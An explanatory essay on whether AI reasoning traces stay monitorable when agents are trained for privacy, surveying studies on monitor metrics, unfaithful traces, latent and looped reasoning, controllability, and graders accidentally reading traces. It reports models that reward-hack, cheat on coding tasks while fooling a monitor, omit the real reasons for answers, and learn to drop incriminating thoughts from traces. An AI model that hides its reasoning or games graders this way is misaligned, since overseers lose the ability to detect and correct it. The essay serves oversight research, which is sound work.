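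G-mean² does not depend on how common misbehaviour is. If only one booking in 1,000 leaked, the same monitor would catch 80 of the 100 leaks in 100,000 bookings and raise 9,990 false alarms. Its g-mean² would still be 0.72, though fewer than one alert in a hundred would be real. Korbak and colleagues note that a monitor with many false alarms can still be useful where the model can easily try again. An assistant can fill in a form again in seconds, but an investigator who opened about 10,000 traces to find 80 leaks would read a great many medical details.

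### Traces compared with actions

OpenAI's December 2025 study used 13 evaluations in 24 environments, of three kinds:

- Intervention tests change one thing in the agent's situation, such as adding a hint, and check whether the monitor can tell that the change affected the agent's behaviour.
- Process tests use problems with few possible solutions, such as a maths problem that only certain theorems can solve, and check whether the monitor can tell which steps the model took.
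- Outcome tests check whether the monitor can predict something measurable about the result, such as whether the model's code cheats.

In almost every setting, monitors that read the trace did far better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. Letting the monitor reason longer helped more when it could see the trace. OpenAI judged most leading reasoning models "fairly monitorable, though not perfectly so". Monitorability was very low on one test, which checked whether a model's reasoning showed that it was trying to please the user.

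Models that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor. OpenAI found that a small model that reasons at length can come close to a larger model that reasons briefly, and that a monitor can learn more from the small model's trace. The small model needs extra computing power to do this, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. But Green and colleagues found that longer traces also contain more private data.

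OpenAI also tried asking the model follow-up questions, such as whether it had done "something sketchy". This helped the monitor, particularly when the model had reasoned only briefly the first time. The questions helped more when the monitor could read the model's reasoning behind its follow-up answers as well as the answers. A company that gives its overseers only the answers would lose much of this benefit.

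These tests are artificial, each checks for only one property, and a model may behave differently if it notices it is being tested. But other developers can repeat them. For example, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses OpenAI's public tests and g-mean² to compare a new model with GLM-5.3-Flash, an open model of similar size, and finds the two level on the process tests.

### Causes and correlations

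A trace that passes the replacement test can't explain the agent's actions, because swapping or deleting it doesn't change them, but it might still help an overseer predict them. Suppose the assistant reads about the kidney disease in the profile and mentions it in the trace, but would ask for a table near the restrooms whatever the trace contained. The profile causes both the mention and the request, so a monitor that sees the mention can guess that the request reveals an illness. This trace could score well under OpenAI's definition, which requires only prediction.

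However, the model doesn't have to mention the disease in its reasoning to make these requests. A later version might stop mentioning it but make the same requests, and the monitor would lose its evidence. Dropping the mention would be harder if the model needed to write it to arrive at the requests.

A developer who made an agent's actions completely independent of its trace would therefore weaken monitoring. The overseer would lose the strongest reason to trust the trace, which is that the model needs it, and would have only the correlation to rely on. Restricting who may read the trace need not weaken monitoring, because the model can still write and use the same text. It may even help. Korbak and colleagues worry that companies whose traces are public would feel pressure to train models to write traces that look safe, but they make no recommendation because public traces would also let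 users spot and report problems.

Researchers can check whether a monitor has found a real cause by running the agent with and without it. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) counts an outcome as caused by an intervention if it happens with the intervention and would not have happened without it. Nobody can usually establish this for a single response, since the same response can't happen both ways, but many runs give a lower limit. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, calculate it like this, where *Y* is the outcome and *X* is 1 with the intervention and 0 without it:

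minimum share caused = [P(*Y* | *X* = 1) − P(*Y* | *X* = 0)] / P(*Y* | *X* = 1)

In the earlier example, the request rate for a table near the restrooms was 60% for guests with kidney disease and 10% for guests with no illness. So at least (0.6 − 0.1) / 0.6, or about 83%, of the requests for guests with the disease happen because of the disease.

Wang and colleagues then divide the share of these cases that the monitor attributes to the intervention by the minimum share, and cap the result at 1. A monitor that attributes only half of the requests to the disease scores 0.5 / 0.83 = 0.6. Unlike g-mean², this score doesn't penalise false alarms, so a monitor that attributed every request to the disease would score 1.

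### When the trace omits the real reason

Researchers call a trace faithful if it reflects what actually led the model to its answer, and many traces aren't faithful. In a typical experiment, researchers add a hint to a question, such as a user's guess at the answer. Sometimes the hint changes the model's answer, but the trace doesn't mention it. Similarly, when Hao and colleagues planted a thought and afterwards asked models to explain themselves, the models usually gave a different reason.

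Korbak and colleagues accept that traces are incomplete, but reply that a monitor can still use them to catch some misbehaviour. They also point out that faithfulness tests typically use simple questions and don't distinguish reasoning a model needs to write out from reasoning it just tends to write out. A model that leaves a hint out of its reasoning on an easy question might still need to write out the steps of a long cyberattack.

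An unfaithful trace can also reveal that the model's answer didn't come from its written reasoning. In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) trained small models to follow a user's hint. On school maths problems, the traces contained only calculations and never mentioned the hint. But when the hint had changed the model's answer, the answer contradicted the last calculation 79% of the time, compared with 4% otherwise. A monitor could notice this contradiction.

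This worked much less well on common-sense questions. The researchers looked for answers that the trace never mentioned, and found them in 26% of the cases where the hint had changed the answer and 7% of the others. Ferreira and colleagues explain that a model can find plausible support for many answers to such questions. The table near the restrooms is more like these questions than like arithmetic, because a trace could justify the table by saying it is easy to reach.

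So a suspicious trace is stronger evidence of a leak than a clean trace is of safety. The monitor in the earlier example flags 170 bookings, 80 of which are leaks, and clears 830, 20 of which are leaks. The chance of a leak is 2.4% among cleared bookings, compared with 10% overall, but that difference is useful only if real leaks resemble the ones in the test. Korbak and colleagues warn that a harmless-looking trace is not strong evidence of safety when the model could have done the harmful reasoning without writing it down.

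### Models that need the trace less

Models can now do much more without writing anything down. UK AISI tests models on maths problems without letting them write out their working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. No model UK AISI had tested before solved problems above about six minutes. These times are estimates of the problems' difficulty, not of how long the model took.

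The jump may be smaller than it appears. When OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, UK AISI cautioned that its early estimate for the model could be too high, because some of the problems might have been in Astra's training data.

UK AISI's wider conclusion, which doesn't depend on this one figure, is that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, December 2, 2026). In the underlying technical report, Taylor and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they had anticipated. In May, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues had already concluded in *Loss of Oversight*, based on 25 interviews with experts, that the foundations of oversight would probably erode unless somebody intervened. UK AISI still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

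OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) looks for the causes of monitorability, which it measures indirectly in two ways. One is how much a model can do without a trace. The other is controllability, or how well a model can follow instructions about what its trace contains.

Models could do more without a trace if they started from a better base model, meaning the model before developers train it to reason and follow instructions. OpenAI measured the quality of base models by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Some architecture changes also let models do more without a trace. Controllability could rise with reinforcement learning (training by reward) and with training on text written by other models. OpenAI calls both performance without a trace and controllability imperfect stand-ins, but concludes that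 models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more intelligent.

The evidence for the base-model effect looks fairly solid. In the LessWrong forum post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) combines results from several sources and finds that models with lower perplexity are consistently better at working without a reasoning trace. This is bad news for overseers because lowering perplexity is one of the main ways to improve models, so developers can't simply stop doing it.

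Controllability is a less reliable guide to monitorability. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared it with measured monitorability across 12 models and found that the relationship depended on what the model had to control and what the monitor had to detect.

Astra's traces are less useful to monitors than those of earlier OpenAI models. In Astra's system card, the safety report released with the model, OpenAI says that the traces contain less incriminating information about misbehaviour, and that a few more declines like this one would leave it much less confident of detecting many kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI also says that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but that nobody intended this (Mills, 2026, *AI models are becoming unknowable*). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects monitoring to keep getting harder.

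For now, the effect on OpenAI's own monitoring seems smaller than this suggests. The company's monitors read Astra's actions as well as its traces, and an OpenAI researcher said at the release that the monitors still worked reliably.

How much an overseer loses when an agent doesn't write down its reasoning depends on the misbehaviour. An agent that breaks into another company's servers over several days probably still has to write a good deal down, but an agent can reveal a diagnosis without doing so. If it types "kidney disease" into a restaurant booking form, a monitor can catch that by reading the form. If it asks for a table near the restrooms, the form doesn't show why, and there may be no other evidence if the model thought of the request without writing anything.

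### Reasoning without words

Some models reason without writing their intermediate steps as text. In this latent reasoning, the model ends each step by feeding the numbers from its top layer straight back into the bottom layer, without first turning them into a word. This takes less compute, because a few of these steps can replace a long written trace. It also undermines the argument that hard tasks require readable text, since text is no longer the only way for information to get from the top layer back to the bottom.

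In August 2026, Ferreira and colleagues tested whether latent reasoning makes models much harder to monitor, as one would expect. They used four versions of Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model. One answered directly, one wrote out its reasoning, and two used different latent reasoning methods, CODI and SIM-CoT. The monitor had to tell when a user's hint had changed the model's answer.

The most consistent monitor was a probe, a small program trained to read the numbers inside the model as it answers. The table shows how well the probes worked on questions from new datasets. A score of 1 means the probe always ranks answers that the hint changed above answers that the hint didn't change, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

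| How the model reasons | Probe's score on maths problems | Probe's score on questions about social situations |
|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Writes out its reasoning | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| Latent reasoning (CODI) | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Latent reasoning (SIM-CoT) | 0.85 | 0.53 |

The probes did nearly as well on maths with latent reasoning as with written reasoning. On social questions, their performance depended more on the kind of latent reasoning than on whether the reasoning was latent. Ferreira and colleagues also translated the latent steps back into words. For maths, the translation often contained numbers from the real calculation, and a monitor trained on it did about as well as one that read written reasoning. For common-sense questions, the translation was mostly unreadable.

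The researchers conclude that latent reasoning isn't necessarily harder to monitor, and that the task and the monitor's access to the model's internals matter more. The result is encouraging but narrow. The model was tiny, they had trained it to follow hints, and following a hint is much simpler than planning an attack. An earlier study also found that latent reasoning helps little with question answering, so there may not have been much reasoning for the probes to detect on those questions.

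Looped models are a less drastic change. They still write a trace, but they run each piece of text through the same layers several times. In the earlier example, a model that could do 10 dependent steps in one pass could do up to 40 with four loops. It would then have to write something down only once during a 50-step task, instead of four times.

The news site The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that might have made its reasoning less transparent. OpenAI disputes the report, according to Mills. Researchers have speculated that the technique is one called looping.

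Wang and colleagues tested Ouro, a family of small looped models from ByteDance that lets researchers choose the number of loops. They gave the models questions along with the correct answer, presented as a user's guess, and in some runs told them not to mention the guess. In those runs, going from four loops to eight lowered the smaller model's monitorability score from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic, from 40.8% to 23.6% on science and from 54.4% to 43.6% on engineering. On the other five tasks, the scores from the reasoning traces stayed fairly stable.

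More loops can therefore make a trace less informative, at least when a model has instructions to hide something. But Wang and colleagues found no evidence that looped models are generally harder to monitor than ordinary models of similar size or depth. The comparison is noisy because the models also differ in their training, and it doesn't show what looping would do in a model as large as Astra.

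Latent reasoning would solve only part of the privacy problem. It produces no text for an outsider to read, so a displayed trace couldn't reveal a diagnosis, but the diagnosis could still influence what the agent books, as it can now. Overseers would need probes of the model's internals, so a business that rents a closed model would depend on the AI company to do the monitoring.

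## How training changes what the reasoning shows

A developer can also train a model to keep private data out of its trace. If the restaurant assistant never writes "kidney disease" while it reasons, nobody can find those words in a displayed trace or a stored log, and an injected request to repeat the reasoning won't produce them. The overseer won't see them either, and the same training may remove other information the overseer needs.

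### Teaching a model to follow instructions about its reasoning

Green and colleagues' placeholder test showed that instructions alone rarely keep private data out of a trace. In *Controllable Reasoning Models Are Private Thinkers*, Puerto, Li and colleagues (2026) suspected that this was part of a wider failure to follow instructions about reasoning. They trained models to follow such instructions in general, then tested whether privacy improved.

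The researchers made their training examples by taking DeepSeek-R1's solutions to school maths problems and having another model rewrite the reasoning to follow an instruction, such as to reason in bullet points or in the voice of Albert Einstein. None of the examples involved privacy. The smallest training set had 1,000 of them. Two larger sets, with 2,000 and 3,000 examples, also included instructions about the answer.

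The training changes only an adapter, which is a small set of extra weights (the numbers a model learns in training) that software can add to a model or remove. The adapters that gave the best control over the trace made the answers worse. Qwen 3 14B followed 90% of instructions about its answers before training, but only 54% with the adapter that worked best for its traces. Puerto and colleagues' solution, staged decoding, uses two adapters:

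1. The model writes its trace with an adapter chosen for following instructions about reasoning.
2. At the end of the trace, software pauses the model and swaps in an adapter chosen for following instructions about answers.
3. The model reads the trace and writes its answer.

Swapping takes almost no time, and it brought Qwen 3 14B back up to 87%. Staged decoding separates the weights, but the model still has the whole trace in its context when it answers.

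Puerto and colleagues ran two privacy tests on six models. The first was Sam and colleagues' password test, with an added rule against writing the password or the secret in the trace. The second used 2,062 real chatbot prompts containing details such as names and locations, which the model was not to repeat anywhere. The table shows scores before training and with staged decoding. A privacy score of 100% means no leaks.

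| Model | Privacy, password test | Privacy, chatbot prompts | Maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 42% → 23% | 35% → 43% | 28% → 15% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 41% → 54% | 46% → 67% | 41% → 22% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 41% → 85% | 52% → 66% | 41% → 23% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 41% → 93% | 56% → 88% | 45% → 28% |
| Phi 4 3.8B | 27% → 52% | 40% → 74% | 35% → 20% |
| Phi 4 14B | 74% → 90% | 48% → 77% | 41% → 26% |

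Privacy rose by an average of 21.7 points on the password test and 22.7 points on the chatbot prompts. Qwen 3 14B gained the most, 51.9 points on the password test, but the smallest model became much less private on the same test.

These averages combine traces and answers, and nearly all of the improvement is in the traces. On the chatbot prompts, five of the six models gave less private answers after training. Phi 4 14B's answers went from 97% private to 82%. On the password test, Qwen 3 4B's answers fell from 95% private to 72%. An assistant that changed this way would mention the kidney disease less often in its reasoning and more often on the booking form. The training therefore suits products that display or store traces better than products whose main risk is a leak in the answer.

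The models also became less useful, though how much depended on the task. On average, they solved 38% of maths problems before training and 22% with staged decoding. On the password test, four of the six models became at least slightly better at giving the secret to users who had the right password. Puerto and colleagues think a larger and more varied training set would reduce the losses, since theirs was mostly school maths.

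### Training on private reasoning directly

Das and colleagues instead trained models on examples of the behaviour they wanted. They generated 350 medical and financial questions, each with an answer and a trace that leaves out personal details. In one example, the user asks for a patient's home address and insurance number. The trace contains the reasoning that both are protected and that the model should refuse, but it doesn't repeat either one.

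Leakage here is the share of tokens in a reasoning trace that repeat personal data from the prompt. Training reduced it from 5.0% to 0.06% for GPT-OSS-20B, from 12.1% to 1.3% for Phi-4, from 6.8% to 1.5% for a small DeepSeek model, and from 3.0% to 0.8% for Llama 3.3 70B. A judge model's scores for usefulness fell by at most 3.3 points out of 100.

They also tried a detailed privacy prompt without any training. By the token measure, this made GPT-OSS-20B and the DeepSeek model leak slightly more, but the judge rated both as more private. It also rated the prompt above training for GPT-OSS-20B and Phi-4. So the finding that stronger models need only a good prompt depends on the judge's ratings being reliable.

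The token measure is also flawed. A 1,000-token trace that states a two-token diagnosis gets a seemingly excellent score of 0.2%, but anyone who reads the trace learns the diagnosis.

Neither kind of training gives a guarantee, because the medical profile is still in the prompt and the model can copy the diagnosis from there.

### Controllability

Puerto and colleagues want models to be able to follow instructions about their reasoning traces, but OpenAI would rather they couldn't. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, from March 2026, measures controllability as the share of traces that comply with such an instruction. It uses more than 13,000 tasks, each combining a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction such as "write only in lower case" or "avoid certain words".

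OpenAI tested 13 models, and their scores ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. The models usually interpreted the instruction correctly, and many wrote in their traces that they were breaking it but continued. OpenAI called this good news because a model that can't keep a word out of its reasoning would probably also fail to keep a bad plan out of it.

The same result is bad for privacy, because a privacy rule is almost exactly an instruction to avoid certain words in the reasoning. A model that could reliably leave out "kidney disease" could presumably leave out other things too.

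Larger models scored somewhat higher, and models scored lower when they reasoned for longer. Telling a model that somebody was monitoring it raised its score slightly. In March, OpenAI also found that one small model's controllability fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning. But by November it had reported that reinforcement learning can raise controllability, so the March result evidently isn't a general rule.

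These tests measure whether a model can follow harmless instructions, not whether it would hide anything. OpenAI treats a rising score as an early warning and has said it will report controllability in its system cards.

### Does privacy training make models harder to monitor?

The closest evidence comes from Yong, Arnav and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training*. After they trained a model to change the style of its reasoning, its monitorability (g-mean²) fell from 0.94 to 0.68, even though none of the training examples involved evading a monitor. Asking the model to be more open recovered much of the loss. Tasks that required written reasoning remained easier to monitor than simple ones.

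Puerto and colleagues' training data also includes instructions about style, so their models may have become harder to monitor too. Neither they nor Das and colleagues measured this, and nobody seems to have tested whether privacy training alone makes models harder to monitor.

In a fair test, researchers would train two copies of a model on the same questions, one with traces that leave out personal details and one with ordinary traces of the same length. They could then run OpenAI's monitorability tests on both copies. The tests should include misbehaviour unrelated to privacy, because the main worry is that a model that learns to leave out one kind of information will also leave out others.

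The result may depend on what the model writes in place of the private data. Suppose the assistant reasons, "Because of [CONDITION], I should ask for a table near the restrooms." The placeholder hides the diagnosis, but a monitor can still see that the request reveals something about the user's health and stop the form. If the assistant has learned not to discuss health, it might write only that the table is easy to reach. Das and colleagues ask for both behaviours in their privacy prompt, which tells the model to use placeholders and never to think about personal information.

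Puerto and colleagues give two reasons for setting this worry aside. First, they cite evidence that traces are often unfaithful, but a monitor can still use an incomplete trace, as Korbak and colleagues argue. Second, Puerto and colleagues argue that a model can't hide the disclosure of private data, because software can find it by matching strings. String matching finds exact copies but misses hints. More importantly, it can confirm that private values are absent from a trace, but it can't show what else the model has stopped writing.

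### The reward as a channel

Training can also let information out of the trace without anyone outside the company reading it. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and a grader, often another language model, scores each one. Training then makes text like that in the high-scoring attempts more likely. If the grader can read the traces, information flows like this:

trace → grader → reward → the model's weights → later traces

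Suppose the assistant writes in its trace that it wants a table near the restrooms because of the kidney disease, and the grader lowers its score for revealing a health problem. The assistant can avoid the penalty next time by not asking for the table, or by asking for it without giving the reason, since the request looks harmless on its own. Both changes raise its score equally.

Developers try to keep graders from seeing a model's reasoning traces because rewarding traces for good behaviour could teach the model to leave out incriminating thoughts when it misbehaves. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* warns of this risk. The company says its earlier research has shown that models can learn to do this, and its policy is not to grade the traces of reasoning models directly.

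In terms of labels, the overseer is a permitted reader of the trace and the grader isn't. Noninterference gives an exact condition. Let x be the task and o the output. The trace doesn't influence the reward if, for any two traces r and r′,

P(reward | x, o, trace r) = P(reward | x, o, trace r′)

A grader that never receives the trace meets this condition. A developer can test any other grader by swapping the trace while keeping the output the same, then checking whether the score changes.

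The condition covers only the automatic channel. If a monitor finds something alarming in a trace and the developers change the training until the alarms stop, information from the trace still reaches the weights through the developers' decisions. This provides far less information than a score for every attempt, but a company that retrained after every alarm could still end up with a model whose traces look clean but whose behavior hasn't changed.

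Proposals for private reasoning would deliberately open the automatic channel. Das and colleagues suggest, as a next step, reinforcement learning that penalises leaks in the trace, and Puerto and colleagues suggest rewarding the model for following instructions as well as for solving the task. Both groups' current methods also train the trace, but on fixed examples, so the model isn't searching for whatever text satisfies a grader.

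### When the grader sees only the output

Hiding reasoning traces from the grader doesn't fully prevent training from affecting them. Grading only the outputs can also make traces less informative, a finding that Yong and colleagues credit to Drori and colleagues (2025).

One likely reason is that the same weights write both the reasoning and the output. If the grader penalises answers that mention a diagnosis, the model may become less likely to mention it anywhere. Another likely reason is that the reward applies to the whole attempt. If reasoning traces that discuss the diagnosis often lead to penalised outputs, training will make those traces rarer, even though the grader never reads them.

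Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) found in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* that traces deteriorated even when training put no pressure on them. They trained a small Qwen model on hard maths problems with a flawed grader that accepted any negative number as correct. As the model learned to exploit the flaw, a monitor that read its traces became much less accurate. The same happened when a model translated mathematical statements into a formal language and the grader checked only that the result was valid code. Rewarding the model for looking honest to the monitor made the problem worse.

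*Monitorability as a Free Gift* found, by contrast, that ordinary reinforcement learning can make models easier to monitor. The gains were negligible when the training tasks were too hard, and could shrink when models were allowed to reason for longer during training.

Small details of the training may also matter. Golechha, Black and Bloom, researchers at UK AISI, compared two runs in which a model learned to cheat on coding tasks. The traces matched what the model did in the run without a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, but not in the run with the penalty. Two runs can't establish a rule, but they show that developers can't assume an ungraded trace will stay informative.

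Using separate weights for the reasoning trace and the answer might help. With staged decoding, a developer could apply penalties for an answer's wording only to the answer adapter. Training the model not to write "kidney disease" in its answers would then leave the weights that generate the trace unchanged.

Limiting a penalty to the answer adapter works less well when the penalty is for what the agent does, because the agent often decides that in its trace. If a penalty for requesting the table reached only the answer adapter, the assistant would go on planning the request and the adapter would learn to leave it off the form. The trace would then no longer match the action, which is bad for monitoring. If the penalty also reached the trace adapter, it could again change what the trace shows. Puerto and colleagues used separate adapters only to improve privacy and instruction following,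 and nobody appears to have tested whether they keep the reward from affecting the trace.

### Accidental grading

Even a company with a rule against grading traces can do it by mistake. Using a new automated system, OpenAI discovered that graders could read traces in some training runs for models it had already released. OpenAI lists the affected models as GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, and two mini models. GPT-5.5 was not affected. The company found no clear loss of monitorability, but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure.

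OpenAI shared a draft of its findings with Redwood Research. Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI's conclusion. The reviewer writes that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern that news of the accidental grading would otherwise have caused.

The main evidence was that access to the traces had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and that the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on monitorability, but it didn't repeat the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

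Comparing scores with and without access to the trace is a noninterference test, and it has the usual weakness that finding no difference doesn't rule out a small one. By Redwood's estimate, access could have changed 1% of the scores without anyone noticing. Graders with access scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts. If the whole training run contained ten trillion tokens, which is Redwood's guess, the affected text could amount to

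1% × 1.5% × 10 trillion = 1.5 billion tokens

That may be more than in almost any published experiment on how quickly training damages monitorability.

Redwood also describes damage that the monitorability score would miss. Suppose a model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the graded traces, and the grader gave lower scores only to those traces. The model could learn to stop mentioning the wish while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same. Redwood puts the chance that the grading suppressed something like this at about 3%. The traces would probably still reveal a harmful action if the model attempted one, but the company would have lost an early sign that something was wrong with the model.

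OpenAI also ran experiments that deliberately graded traces, and all but one had more affected samples than any released model. Redwood considers this good evidence about the properties the experiments measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounds. But a model's rare remarks about its goals might change much faster.

Anthropic has made the same mistake. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, graders could see the traces in 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The post notes that Anthropic wasn't relying much on readable traces in its case for the models' safety. It also praised OpenAI for apparently preventing such training, before OpenAI's own accidents came to light.

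Redwood doesn't think companies should focus only on preventing accidental grading of a model's reasoning. Grading outputs may have changed the reasoning traces more than the small amount of accidental grading did. OpenAI also trains some models on text from earlier ones, so a fault in one model's reasoning can pass to the next.

### Training traces to reveal more

If training can make traces less informative, it should also be able to make them more informative. The most direct method is to reward traces that help a monitor reach the right conclusion. *Learning to Be Monitored* tested this method and two others that train a model on its own improved outputs. All three generally raised monitorability, though the amount varied between models and monitors. But rewarding the monitor's success again means grading the trace, and it requires someone to know in advance what the monitor should look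 for.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, avoid both problems by rewarding a trace for how much it reveals about the output, whatever the output is. The model writes several traces and outputs for the same prompt. For each output, software calculates how likely the model was to produce it after its own trace, and compares this with the average over all the traces:

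reward = log [ P(output | prompt, own trace) / average P(output | prompt, any of the traces) ]

The researchers also divide this by the length of the output. Suppose there are four traces, and the model would request a table near the restrooms with probability 0.8 after the first and 0.1 after each of the others. The average is 0.275. If the request came from the first trace, it is 2.9 times as likely after that trace as on average, so the trace gets a positive reward. If the request were equally likely after all four traces, the ratio would be 1 and the reward would be zero. This is the replacement test in reverse, because a trace gets a reward only if swapping it for another would change the output.

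A model could in principle earn this reward with a private code in which "lovely", for example, means a table near the restrooms. To discourage this, the training penalises changes in how the model responds to a given trace. This makes it harder for the model to change what its traces mean, though it can still change which ones it writes.

The researchers first used this method to repair models whose traces had become less informative. After GPT-OSS-120B was trained for brevity, its traces left out steps that a monitor would need. The method recovered 56% of the lost monitorability on science questions while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. It recovered only 24% on competition maths.

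They also partly repaired a small Qwen model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks and fool a monitor. The share of its cheating that the monitor caught rose from 1.4% to 37.4%, while false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. The model also cheated in 27% of attempts, down from 86%. The monitor still missed most of the remaining cheating.

The training also improved traces in undamaged models. On one set of harmful requests, a monitor's accuracy at predicting whether a small DeepSeek model would respond safely rose from 60.5% to 70.2%, averaged over safe and unsafe responses. The one test of controllability found no noticeable increase after the researchers adjusted for trace length.

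All of these models are small or deliberately altered, and nobody knows whether the gains would last through later training or appear in stronger agents. The training can also lengthen the traces, whose average length rose from 33 sentences to 61 on a set of ethical questions. Longer traces tend to contain more private data, so this training may worsen the privacy problem.

A trace can also predict an output without containing the information a monitor needs. In their February paper, Anwar and colleagues prove that reading the trace can raise the best possible monitor's accuracy by at most √(2*I*), where *I* is the information, in nats, that the trace adds to the prompt about the property being monitored. For example, if *I* is 0.02 nats (about 0.03 bits), the gain is at most √0.04, or 20 percentage points. Training that rewards information about the output as a whole may add no information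 about the monitored property.

The researchers also tested whether a model would game the reward if the prompt explained how the reward worked. One version of the prompt raised the share of traces that repeated the answer at least twice from 4% to 55%, but a judge model classified only about 1% of attempts as deliberate gaming. The reward barely increased, because repeating an answer doesn't help much when the other traces lead to the same answer.

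Training for monitorability and training for privacy may be compatible, though no published study seems to have combined them. A trace with a placeholder, such as "Because of [CONDITION], ask for a table near the restrooms", predicts the agent's request as well as a trace that names the disease, so it should earn about the same monitorability reward. But a trace that contains only "ask for a table near the restrooms" should earn about the same reward too, even though it omits the reason. A developer who wanted the monitor to see that the request reveals an illness would have to train the agent separately to include the reason.
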